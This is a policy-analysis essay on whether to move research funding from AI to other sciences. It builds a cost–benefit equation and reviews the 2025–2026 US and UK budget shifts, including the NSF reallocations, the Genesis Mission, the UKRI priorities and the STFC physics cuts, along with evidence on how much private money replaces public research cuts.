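# Moving research money from AI to other fields: what is gained, what knowledge is lost, and how to weigh it against risk

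## What moving research money away from AI means, and what has to be counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) research means building computer systems that write, reason and act on their own, and studying how they behave. Companies, governments and charities pay for it. Moving research money away from AI means that one or more of these funders spend less on AI research and put the difference into something else, such as vaccines, astronomy, or methods for keeping AI systems under control. In 2025 and 2026, governments have mostly moved money toward AI. For example, the White House pledged $5 billion to AI for science, and Scientific American reported that the money would come out of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies.

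People want to move research money away from AI for two largely unrelated reasons. Some think AI is becoming dangerous faster than anyone is learning to control it, and they want less AI research so that progress slows down. Others are not especially afraid of AI but think other sciences would make better use of the money. The two groups could support the same budget and then disagree about whether it had worked. For example, if companies paid for all the AI research that the government dropped, biology would still have its extra money, but AI progress would not have slowed.

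### Why people want the shift, and why others object

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists ways to slow a dangerous technology, including reducing general funding for AI and moving people and money from very large models to other projects. She also includes outright halts to some kinds of work, which depend more on rules than on budgets. The reasoning depends on the difference between capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, leaves less time for safety research. Much of that research consists of evaluating the systems that exist at a given level of power, and safety researchers get fewer months at each level when developers race to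 the next. The race also pulls workers into capability research who might otherwise have worked on safety.

A recent proposal for delay comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this but does not predict it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. The plan relies mainly on an international deal and much greater openness at the AI companies. Moving research grants is a far milder way to seek delay, and it would be a mistake to credit it with anything like ten years.

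The complaint that other sciences are losing out to AI is largely that public AI funding duplicates private spending. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*, economist Scott Wallsten asked why the US government needed to add AI money when technology companies looked set to spend over $300 billion on AI in 2025 alone. He argued that public money should fill the gaps that companies leave. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argued that defunding other research also hurts a country's AI, by leaving it short of problems worth solving. Both pieces object more to cuts elsewhere than to AI's own budget. Wallsten says he is not against public support for AI, and the other piece calls for Congress to spend more on giving researchers a fair footing in the field. Neither makes the case for taking existing money out of AI, which would require showing that the next dollar does more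 good elsewhere.

The main objection to moving money out of AI is that AI research speeds up every other field, so moving money from AI to biology could slow biology down. Scientists seem to believe something like this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time into more research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of their respondents expect AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field.

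The results of both studies should be discounted somewhat. Staff from Google and OpenAI, which sell these systems, worked on the studies, the scientists reported the gains themselves, and Liao and colleagues studied people who had already enrolled in a ChatGPT plan. Codreanu and colleagues also found that the bottleneck moves to a later stage of research, with scientists reporting a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The journalist Peter Hall described the same bottleneck in laboratory work in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

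A bigger gap in this evidence is that the hours saved come from models that already exist. A cut to next year's AI research would leave those models in place but lose whatever the next ones would have added, and a survey about current use cannot measure that loss.

### The terms

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up when money, people or equipment go to something else. If a funder has one grant left and gives it to a language-model project, the opportunity cost is the malaria trial that was next in line. It can be hard to find out what was next in line. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's £9-billion-a-year funding agency, is setting up a single AI programme across its research councils while its physics and astronomy council has to make large savings, but those savings may have other causes. Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending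 to come* reports that the agency's chief executive attributes the physics council's trouble to energy prices, exchange rates and projects that cost more than planned.

*Social return* is everything society gains from a dollar of research, including gains that the funder does not capture. A firm that develops a cheap test for a disease, for example, earns the price of the test, while the social return also includes the years of life that patients gain. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, similarly covers all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, but it counts only UK residents. That is a serious restriction for AI, whose discoveries and possible disasters both cross borders. A treasury that follows the rule will undercount both.

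*Average return* is the gain per dollar across all past spending, and *marginal return* is the gain from the next dollar. A field can have a high average return because of one discovery forty years ago and a low marginal return because its next grant would go to a proposal that reviewers barely liked. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Matt Clancy, 2024) tries to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers, and it estimates the social return of the average dollar of science. Anyone deciding whether to move money needs the marginal return in both AI and the other field, which is much harder to estimate.

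A *spillover* is a benefit that research in one place brings to people or fields that did not pay for it. Wallsten's example is reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward, which goes back to the psychologist B.F. Skinner's experiments on animals. Spillovers are the part of the social return that funders most easily overlook. *Cut Research Funding, Weaken the Nation*, a letter opposing American science cuts, argues that openly shared research benefits the whole world. Spillovers also complicate any plan to slow AI by cutting its funding, because psychology, mathematics and neuroscience can all contribute to AI later. Money moved to psychology this year might speed AI up again, though quite possibly decades from now.

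*Replacement* happens when other funders pay for AI research that one funder has stopped funding. For example, a company replaces a grant when it hires a university team whose grant has run out and lets the team continue the same project.

### What can move, and where it can go

Public grants are the easiest research money to move, because a legislature or agency can budget less for AI and more for another field. But moving them may be the wrong way to slow AI, since large laboratories outside universities currently drive its progress. Clancy notes this when explaining why his model leaves out AI risk.

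Company research spending is harder to redirect. A government can seldom order a firm to give its research budget to another field, but it can tax the firm and spend the proceeds. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, which makes a levy more feasible than many other kinds of rule. They also warn that firms may shift their computing to places with lower taxes, that a levy may hold back innovation, and that it is hard to define which activities count as AI. The levies that American politicians have proposed would not mainly fund other sciences. Fortune (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would put a one-time 50% tax on the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in them. It also describes a plan from Senator Ron Wyden for an excise tax that would partly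 go to workers displaced by AI. Such a levy would shift money to research only if Congress separately decided to spend the proceeds that way.

People and their computing equipment also have to be counted. If an agency ends an AI grant and the researcher takes a job at an AI company, the researcher is still working on AI even though the grant money has moved. Researchers who do leave AI face the *pivot penalty*, which is the fall in the impact of their work as they move further from their earlier topics. Computing equipment is also more useful in some fields than others. Processors that train AI models can also simulate proteins or weather, but they do little for a field that is short of telescopes or nurses to run trials.

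The smallest change would be to move the money to AI safety research, which is still part of AI. Researchers would need less retraining than for any other move. But safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, because a method that makes a system more dependable often makes it more useful too. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even several years of separation could be valuable if AI that transforms society might arrive soon. Speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones in this way is called differential technological development.

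Moving money to fields that defend against catastrophe, such as vaccine research and the detection of new pathogens, can lower the danger even if AI research does not slow at all. But Clancy models the possibility that advances in biology will let more people engineer deadly viruses, so a transfer from AI to the life sciences could exchange one catastrophic risk for another, depending on which biology it funds.

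The case for moving money to an unrelated field, such as astronomy, rests on the ordinary value of knowledge and training. Chris Lintott (2026), in *Cuts to fundamental research will hurt the UK’s leadership in astronomy*, notes that astronomy students leave with skills in data analysis and machine learning that employers value, and that companies investing in AI depend on a strong scientific base. This is a good argument for funding astronomy, but it also means that money moved there to slow AI would still help AI slightly.

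### The equation

Clancy calls the choice between faster science and greater safety "a question of magnitudes", and the same goes for moving money out of AI. There are real considerations on each side, so someone has to put them in one unit and add them up. Suppose a funder moves a sum of money out of AI research, and compare the world in which it does so with the world in which it does not. The field that receives the money produces more, AI research produces less, and the chance of a catastrophe changes. In dollars, the net gain N is:

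N = (1 − k)bM − faM + Vd

- M is the money moved.
- b is the value that a dollar creates in the receiving field when researchers already at home there spend it.
- k is the share of that value lost in the move, because people have to retrain, laboratories take time to build and equipment fits badly.
- f is the share of the cut that other funders do not replace. It is zero if they make up the whole sum and one if they make up none of it.
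- a is the value of a dollar of AI research, including its use in other sciences but leaving catastrophe out.
- V is the value of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of its future.
- d is the fall in the probability of such an event. It may be negative, in which case the move has made the world more dangerous.

The evidence below is much better for some of these than for others. Putting a price on V, in particular, requires a model of how much future generations count.

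Both a and b are marginal returns, and they stay constant only while M is small. A large transfer would lower b, as the receiving field ran out of its best proposals, and raise a, as AI funders dropped projects they valued more. Like a, b must exclude effects on the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the benefit of a vaccine programme that prevents a pandemic would be counted in both b and d.

Whether a low or high fraction f is better depends on the motive for the shift. Someone who wants money for other sciences should hope that f is low, because AI then loses little and the term faM is close to zero. A slowdown requires a high f, so anyone who wants one must also accept the full loss of AI's benefits. The fraction could even exceed one. The University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority* credits public spending on genetics with helping to make the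 commercial genomics industry possible. If public AI grants work the same way, cutting them also prevents company research that would have followed.

The probability term depends on the effects of slower capability research and of the receiving field's work on safety, and either can increase risk instead of reducing it. Grace lists several reasons people give for thinking faster AI is safer: steady progress may be less dangerous than sudden jumps, safety work may be most useful just before the risky systems arrive, and advanced AI may reduce other threats to humanity. If these effects outweigh the safety gained by slowing AI, then slowing it lowers N through the probability term as well as through the lost AI research.

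Setting N to zero and solving for d gives the *break-even risk reduction*, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that makes the shift worth its cost:

d = M[fa − (1 − k)b] / V

When the receiving field gains more than AI loses, (1 − k)b is greater than fa and the right-hand side is negative. The shift is then worthwhile without any safety benefit, and could be worthwhile even if it slightly increased risk. When AI loses more, the shift is worthwhile only if d is large enough, and the larger V is, the smaller d needs to be.

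The equation leaves out the value of whatever funders would otherwise have done with the money they use to replace part of the cut. If a company pays for the dropped AI project by closing a materials laboratory, N is too high by the value of the lost materials research.

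## Who pays for AI research, and how budgets moved toward it in 2025 and 2026

A funder can only move money that it already spends on AI research, so M in the equation can't exceed that amount. The amount is hard to find because nobody keeps an agreed total. The US government, for example, has no central research budget, and each agency mostly draws up its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) put federal research and development of every kind at an estimated $192.2 billion for fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. How much of that is AI research depends heavily on the definition.

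### Why AI research is hard to count

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, does not label its projects as AI or non-AI. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to classify 58,746 projects from fiscal 2025 by their titles, abstracts and keywords. They instructed it to count a project only if developing or applying AI was a substantial part of the work, which ruled out ordinary statistics. The model classified 9,363 projects, or 15.9%, as AI. These received an average of $675,129 each, 13.4% more than the average for the rest. Multiplying the number of AI projects by their average funding gives about $6.3 billion a year, or nearly 18% of the total funding for the projects studied.

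That estimate is less certain than it looks. Nananukul and Kejriwal give no error rate for the sorting, and non-AI projects outnumber AI projects by about five to one, so even a small error rate could noticeably change the AI share. If the model wrongly labelled 5% of ordinary projects as AI and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 11.5%.

A bigger problem is that most of these projects are medical. Typical ones predict how patients will respond to a treatment or plan radiotherapy automatically, and nearly a fifth of them are about cancer. Cancelling them would do very little to slow the large general-purpose models that worry people. It would also make no sense for someone who thinks AI is taking money from medicine, because this money already goes to medicine.

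The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research outside medicine, including research on AI. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $655.2 million for AI at the NSF, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Scientific American's *Trump administration proposes massive budget cuts to science* reports that the request would cut funding for basic AI research at the agency by 32%. If both figures cover the same spending, the NSF had been spending about $960 million a year on AI.

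The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and standards, has $56 million for AI in fiscal 2026. In March 2026, the Department of Energy offered $293 million for teams that apply AI to scientific and technical problems (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*), though some of those awards run for three years.

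These four agencies therefore put roughly $1.3 billion a year into AI research excluding medical projects, or roughly $7.6 billion including them. Neither total includes the Defense Department. It accounts for 62% of the research and development money the White House requested for fiscal 2026, so its AI work could easily be larger than the NSF's.

Britain has one dominant civilian funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), but its AI spending is also hard to determine. techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy* gives a total of more than £1.6 billion. Li Huiyu's *英国物理科研设施面临关闭风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Nature, says this total covers four years. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) says that AI spending will rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030. The two figures can't cover the same spending, because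 four years of spending that only reaches £400 million at the end must add up to less than £1.6 billion. The most likely explanation is that techUK's total includes AI projects that researchers propose out of curiosity, while the lower figure covers only UKRI's targeted programme.

### What share a government could move

Company spending is far larger than any of this. The $300 billion that Scott Wallsten cited for 2025 is more than the whole federal research budget, but most of it pays for data centres and the processors inside them. Only some of that is research. A company can use the same processors to train an experimental model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, and outsiders seldom learn how it divided the time. Companies also pay researchers' salaries in addition to this spending.

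Any split is therefore close to a guess. Companies spent about $30 billion on AI research in 2025 if a tenth of the $300 billion went to research, and about $100 billion if a third did. The table shows each public funder's share of the combined total under each assumption.

| Public funder | AI research per year | Share if companies spend $30 billion | Share if companies spend $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
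| NSF | about $0.96 billion | 3% | 1% |
| NSF, NIST, Energy and NIH together | about $7.6 billion | 20% | 7% |
| UKRI, by 2030 | about $0.53 billion | 2% | 0.5% |

The NSF row matters most to anyone who wants to slow AI down. If the NSF ended all its AI grants, AI research would shrink by roughly 1% to 3%, and by less if companies hired the researchers. The 20% in the second row is mostly medical research funded by the NIH. If company research has grown since 2025, every share in the table is too high.

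Other countries would also carry on with AI research. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘* cites OECD data in which China's total research spending passed America's in 2024, at $1.03 trillion against $1.01 trillion after adjusting for prices. A tax could reach company money that a grant cut can't, but almost all the changes governments made in 2025 and 2026 were to their own budgets.

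### What happened to American budgets

Congress sets each US agency's budget, and the White House can only propose one. For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed deep cuts to science, which Congress mostly rejected. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Energy Department's science office and NIST received slightly more money, while the NSF's budget fell. The NSF received $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before.

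The larger shift happened inside the NSF. According to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, its main research account received $7,176.5 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Over those two years, the agency raised the budget of its technology directorate, created in 2022, by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older directorates lost a combined $860 million, or 16%. Social sciences fell by 40%, biology by 27%, geosciences by 22% and engineering by 17%. Congress had told the NSF not to let any directorate fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six older directorates fell by more than that.

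Widder treats this as a clean experiment because the total did not change, but starting from 2024 makes the technology directorate's growth look larger. The directorate had about $880 million in 2023 and then, as Widder points out, took the biggest cut of any directorate in 2024. It has grown by only about 2% since 2023. Widder's comparison with 2021 is more convincing. Since then, the technology directorate has grown by 144%, while the six older directorates have shrunk by 17% before adjusting for inflation.

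The NSF has also been slow to hand out money. R&D World reports that the agency funded about 8,800 new research grants in fiscal 2025, compared with 11,000 the year before. In June 2026 the journal Science reported that the agency was cutting hundreds of core programmes by 20% to 30% or more, months after Congress had approved the budget. By the end of that month the NSF had made about half as many awards as a year earlier.

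In October the New York Times reported that the NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes the story. This sum should not be added to Widder's $860 million, because Widder compares planned budgets for different parts of the agency rather than money withheld, and the two sums may overlap.

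Meanwhile, in November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through AI. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. A law passed that July had already set aside $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI in nuclear security. The $293 million that the Energy Department offered in March 2026 was for Genesis.

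The sums grew in July 2026. That month the White House published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report on research strategy, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee about the $5 billion pledge to boost AI in government-backed research. The money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

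Kovac gives no timetable for the $5 billion, and doesn't separate money agencies already planned to spend on AI from money they will take from other subjects. If agencies spent it all in one year on top of existing plans, the pledge would equal more than half of the NSF's budget, but if they spread it over ten years and counted existing AI grants toward it, almost no money would move to AI.

### The 2027 request and what Congress did with it

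The White House's request for fiscal 2027 proposes much deeper cuts than those Congress has accepted. It would cut the NSF's budget by 55%, to $3.96 billion, and the agency expects it could then fund only 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%. NASA's science division would lose 47% of its budget and the NIH 13%.

The request would also cut the NSF's AI research. Alessandra Zimmermann, who tracks science budgets at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Scientific American that the administration plans to increase applied AI and quantum research at the defence and energy departments. Basic research at the NSF would fall by 32% in AI and 37% in quantum science. AI would still be cut less than most of the agency's work. On the estimate above, its share of the NSF's budget would rise from about 11% to about 17%, though the budget itself would be much smaller.

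NIST's proposed budget comes closest to moving money directly from other fields to AI. In its programme for emerging technologies, the request would raise AI funding by $17 million, to $73 million, while cutting quantum work by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. Most of the AI increase would go to a centre that evaluates AI systems for weaknesses and national security threats, so this is partly a move toward safety research. These sums are small, though, and NIST's headline cut of 54% overstates what its scientists would lose, because about two-thirds of it comes from removing one-time projects that Congress had added.

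None of these cuts had become law by the November 2026 election. In May, a House committee approved a bill with $7 billion for the NSF, a 20% cut (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026). Congress then postponed the decision with a stopgap bill that kept spending at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11 (Harvard University, *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11*, 2026). The University of Washington reported after the election that legislators were still trying to finish the 2027 bills before the stopgap ran out.

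Congress mostly kept the old totals for American science funding, while the White House and the agencies shifted money into AI within those totals.

### Whether AI caused the American losses

Even if the technology directorate had spent its entire $283 million increase on AI, that would account for only about a third of the $860 million that the older NSF directorates lost. Most of the rest went to agency-wide programmes, mission support and polar research.

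Much of the technology directorate's money does not go to AI. By law, 41% of its 2025 budget went to small businesses. The NSF has not explained where the money from the June cuts was going, but agency sources told Science they suspected it was paying for X-Labs, a programme in the directorate that will give independent research teams $1.5 billion over a decade. The NSF announcement lists scientific instruments and quantum systems as the programme's first two topics, and mentions AI only as one of several methods for building better instruments.

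The computing directorate, the natural place to fund basic AI research, was also among the six that lost money. This suggests that the administration prefers applied work with a definite goal, which benefits AI among other subjects, rather than simply wanting to move money into AI.

The social sciences lost the most, and little of that loss was due to AI. According to Scientific American, NSF leaders told staff in April 2026 that they would dissolve the social sciences directorate, citing the budget request, which included no funding for it. The agency said it would keep some grants that fit the administration's priorities. The administration would probably have wanted to close the directorate even without the AI money.

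### The administration's case and its critics

The administration mainly argues that federal research is spread too thinly. Finkelstein's *FY27 Science Budget* summarises a White House memo that concentrates on five areas: emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing, energy, security, health and biotechnology, and space. Kratsios also thinks the grant system has become too cautious. He told the House committee that fewer grants now aim for groundbreaking ideas, and that the NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

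Brian Stone, who runs the NSF in the absence of a permanent director, makes a related argument in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026). Because industry and philanthropy now pay for more basic research than they once did, he wants the agency to fund a planned mix of projects and use AI to speed up discovery. He says its commitment to foundational research has not changed. The agency has since invited proposals for $1.5 billion of such research, in fields including physics, biology, geosciences and astronomy (FedScoop, *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*). It may not award the full amount, because the money depends on what Congress provides.

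The point about industry seems accurate, but if public money should fill the gaps that companies leave, as Wallsten argues, that point is a reason to fund glaciology or sociology over AI.

A better argument for Genesis is that companies may not build the scientific datasets and shared computers that public laboratories need. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, says that the government has too few AI supercomputers and that the United States must not fall behind China in AI-driven discovery. Supporting Genesis for these reasons doesn't require cutting the NSF.

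Critics mostly object to the cuts rather than the AI money. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, told Liu that Genesis was a good thing to do, but he worries that it comes alongside a 55% cut to the agency whose grants helped develop AI. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, called the request for NASA "an extinction-level event for science." Congress turned down similar cuts a year earlier, though Dreier's worry would be fair if it passed this request.

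Liu also cites an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, who said a lack of money had led his computer science department to limit recruitment to three graduate research scholars. The limit began in 2024, before the current administration took office, so the recent shift can't have caused it.

### Britain's new allocations

In Britain the total budget was rising. The government gave UKRI £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Li reports that the agency's yearly budget will rise from £8.8 billion in 2025–26 to £10 billion in 2029–30, and that most of the increase will go to government priorities, including AI, support for industry, training and computing.

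UKRI also changed how it divides the money. It used to announce a total for each research council, but in December 2025 it instead announced sums for broad purposes, such as curiosity-driven research, government priorities and support for innovative companies. Times Higher Education reported that the curiosity-driven money would stay broadly flat.

The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a British advocacy group, complained that UKRI's new budget categories are hard to compare with past budgets. Without a matching figure for earlier years, nobody outside UKRI can tell how much of the £1.6 billion for AI is new. The group also notes that UKRI plans to adjust its budgets as it goes, so the final spending may not match the plan.

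In *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI's budget between 2026 and 2030*, UKRI's chief executive makes the case for the new approach. He regards the rising budget as a vote of confidence in research at a time when public money is tight, and says UKRI has a duty to make the biggest difference it can to people's lives and livelihoods. Priorities other than AI also benefit, with techUK listing £1.5 billion for life sciences, £1.3 billion for advanced manufacturing and £1.2 billion for clean energy.

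### The physics and astronomy cuts

The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the part of UKRI that funds physics and astronomy, did not share in the rise. On 28 January 2026 its head, Michele Dougherty, wrote to researchers that funding for astronomy, particle physics and nuclear physics would fall by 30%. In Space.com's *UK government proposes 30% budget cut to astronomy and physics research*, Robert Massey of the Royal Astronomical Society called it the deepest percentage cut in at least a generation.

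Six months later, in July, STFC said the science budget for those three subjects would instead fall by 2.7% over four years. That means £6 million a year less by 2030, according to Wen Lele (2026) in *英国物理学家和天文学家对经费削减感到愤怒*, another Chinese summary of Nature's reporting. STFC said it had listened to researchers and protected postdoctoral posts and opportunities for PhD students.

But the 2.7% doesn't include cuts to shared facilities and laboratories. Li reports that three large facilities, which produce X-rays, neutrons and laser light for scientists in many fields, will lose 15% of their yearly funding, or about £28 million, by 2030. STFC's national laboratories and research campuses will lose another £14 million a year. Together these losses are seven times the £6 million. The neutron source will run its beamlines 66% of the time, down from 80%, and hundreds of people are likely to lose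 their jobs.

Individual projects lost funding too. Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026) reports that the Jodrell Bank observatory may have to close after losing £2.8 million of support. Wen adds that this is the only research funding for its Lovell telescope, which has operated since 1957. Britain also withdrew about £49 million from an upgrade to LHCb, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, and £58.8 million from a planned American collider. LHCb's leaders warned that the experiment could end early with 80% of its data uncollected.

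STFC dropped the planned 30% cut that people still quote, but British physics is losing considerably more than the 2.7% figure suggests. The Institute of Physics calls the cuts "ruinous", according to *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026).

Some of the loss may come from people leaving. Times Higher Education's *UK physics postdocs ‘planning for alternative employment’* describes a survey of 405 early-career researchers, 69% of whom planned to leave the country for their next job. Two physicists from the affected fields ran the survey, and unhappy researchers may have been more likely to answer it, so I would not read the 69% as a forecast.

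### Whether AI caused the British losses

Times Higher Education puts the overrun at about £600 million over four years. STFC blames it on energy prices and exchange rates, which UKRI's chief executive also cited, along with higher staff costs and a larger portfolio of activities. These costs are very likely real, and they would have gone up even without an AI programme.

The costs do not explain why STFC has to absorb them. The overrun comes to about 1.6% of UKRI's four-year budget, and STFC's core budget is flat while UKRI's total is rising. UKRI could have covered the overrun with a little over a third of the money it has set aside for AI, with the £1 billion that Wen says it will spend on quantum technologies, or by taking a little from each of its priorities.

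AI is one of several priorities that Britain chose over physics, so no one can trace a particular pound from physics to AI. If UKRI had given AI a lower priority, the money might well have gone to quantum computing or clean energy, leaving Jodrell Bank in the same position. Cutting AI budgets therefore won't necessarily return money to the fields that lost out when those budgets rose, unless the new budget requires it.

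Tara Shears, a physicist at the University of Liverpool, makes much the same argument for physics as Lintott does for astronomy, and concludes that the cuts will undermine the growth the government wants. This is plausible, but to settle the matter she would also need to show that the AI, quantum and life-science programmes produce less growth per pound.

### Private investment

Public budgets can't show whether AI also draws private capital away from other research, such as work at biotechnology and climate companies. AI's rising share of venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, is often cited as evidence that it does, but this evidence is weak because the total can rise too. For example, if annual venture capital grew from $100 billion to $150 billion while AI's portion grew from $30 billion to $80 billion, AI's share would rise from 30% to 53%, but other companies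 would still get $70 billion. Even if biotechnology funding did fall, analysts would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates and drug prices.

Technology companies were set to spend $300 billion on AI in 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether AI displaced spending on other fields either. Much of the money came from the profits of very large firms, which would probably have spent it on other computing projects or returned it to shareholders. Little of it would otherwise have gone to a company developing a malaria drug. Displacement is more likely in venture funds, because each fund has a fixed sum to invest, and a partner who backs an AI company has less left for a battery company. But excitement about AI may also bring new money into the funds. I think some displacement is likely, but I would not estimate how much.

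The British government has told STFC's facilities to cover more of their running costs from commercial income, and STFC will check their progress in 2027 and 2028. If they miss their targets, at least one of the three large facilities will close. Li reports that a comparable laboratory in France earns about 5% of its income from industry, and one in Switzerland about 7%. Mark Johnson, who handles partnerships at the French laboratory, says it would take at least three to five years for such income to offset a large budget gap. The British facilities could therefore miss their targets even if AI took no private money away from them.

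## How far a cut or a levy would reduce AI research

When a public funder stops paying for an AI project, a company may hire the researchers or sponsor the work, or another country may pay for something similar. If nobody does, the work stops. The share of the cut that nobody replaces is f.

### What happens after a public funder withdraws

The best evidence on f comes from American universities and covers many sciences, not AI in particular. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared researchers who were already in a narrow field when its total federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40% with researchers whose fields never had such a fall. The cuts came from congressional budget decisions and seem to have had little to do with how promising the science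 was, so the difference between the two groups should mostly be due to the cuts.

After a cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14%. In fields where companies paid for any research, researchers' private funding rose by 29%.

We can estimate f from these numbers. Suppose a researcher used to get a tenth of her money from companies. A 29% rise in that tenth adds 2.9% of her original total. Her total still fell by 14%, so she must have lost about 17% from other sources, and companies replaced about a sixth of that loss. That makes f about 0.83. If companies had originally supplied a fifth of her money, f would be about 0.71. Both values are rough because the 29% applies only to fields that had company money, while the 14% applies to everyone.

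For AI, f may well be lower than this. University grant records miss researchers who move to a company and continue their work there, as AI researchers often do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites a study in which a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. AI companies can also offer more money than most firms that sponsor university work. In 2004, the US government gave rising corporate funding as one reason for cutting the university computer science budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from $214 million to $123 million.

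Another reason to expect a low f, which Babina and colleagues mention, is that the supply of trained researchers responds slowly to money. If public grants mainly draw people away from companies, ending the grants makes it easier for companies to hire.

But public money can also attract private money, which raises f. In the same study, a federal cut lowered a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech company by about 80% of the average chance, with the largest effect among graduate students and postdocs. The research those companies would have done is also lost, and a count of university grants misses it. The opinion piece from the University of Chicago traces ChatGPT back to university work that the NSF funded, and driverless cars to a DARPA competition. These successes were picked after the fact, so they don't show how many company dollars a typical grant attracts. They also took many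 years, so a cut made now would barely reduce company research in this way during the next few years, the period that worries people who expect dangerous AI soon.

For academic AI grants, an f between about 0.5 and 0.8 seems plausible over the first few years. This range is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to start-ups or company hiring could reasonably choose a value outside it.

There is less evidence on how much research other countries would replace. In IPM Newsroom's *What losing billions in federal grants means for universities, and the nation*, one interviewee says that China and other competitors are increasing their research investment, and does not expect American industry to take over the government's role. But most of that foreign spending would have happened anyway. Only the extra spending that an American cut causes counts as replacement, such as the money a Chinese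 university spends to recruit a laboratory whose American grant has ended.

When the money that replaces a cut comes from other AI research, f (the fall in AI research funding per dollar cut) can look lower than it is. Suppose companies replace $20 million of a $100 million cut to university projects with money from their own AI laboratories. A survey of the university projects would put f at 0.8, but the companies' laboratories now have $20 million less to spend, so total AI research funding still falls by $100 million and f is actually 1.

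### Which research a public cut would hit

Public money matters much more to published AI research than to AI research as a whole. Gnewuch and Ruas examined papers from ten leading AI conferences and used the acknowledgements to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers, companies funded 10%, and the other 39% named no funder.

This is compatible with the NSF paying for only 1% to 3% of AI research, because conference papers cost little compared with training a large model, and companies such as OpenAI mostly publish through their own channels. Company employees who write conference papers may have no outside grant to acknowledge, so some of the 39% is probably company work. A cut to public funding would therefore remove a lot of open research but very little of the work that produces the largest models.

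Company funding would not replace the open research lost to a cut. After the cuts that Babina and colleagues studied, researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers tended to be the more basic and more cited ones. Researchers' chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, though the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. In more than 40% of cases where a private organisation owned a researcher's patent, it also funded the researcher, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. Company contracts usually give the sponsor broad rights over the results, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or start a business.

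Some people who want to slow AI might welcome more secrecy, because rivals would learn less from each other. But outsiders would also find it harder to check what the companies are building.

Independent evaluation and safety research are probably the hardest to replace. Companies have some reason to make their own products safe, but they have less reason to pay a university to publish their models' faults than to hire people who can make those models more powerful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026, though this is the company's own figure and a single week may not be typical. If a government cut all its AI research by the same percentage, companies would hire the people who build more capable systems but would have little reason to fund the lost evaluation work. Cuts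 made for the sake of safety should therefore exempt evaluation and safety grants.

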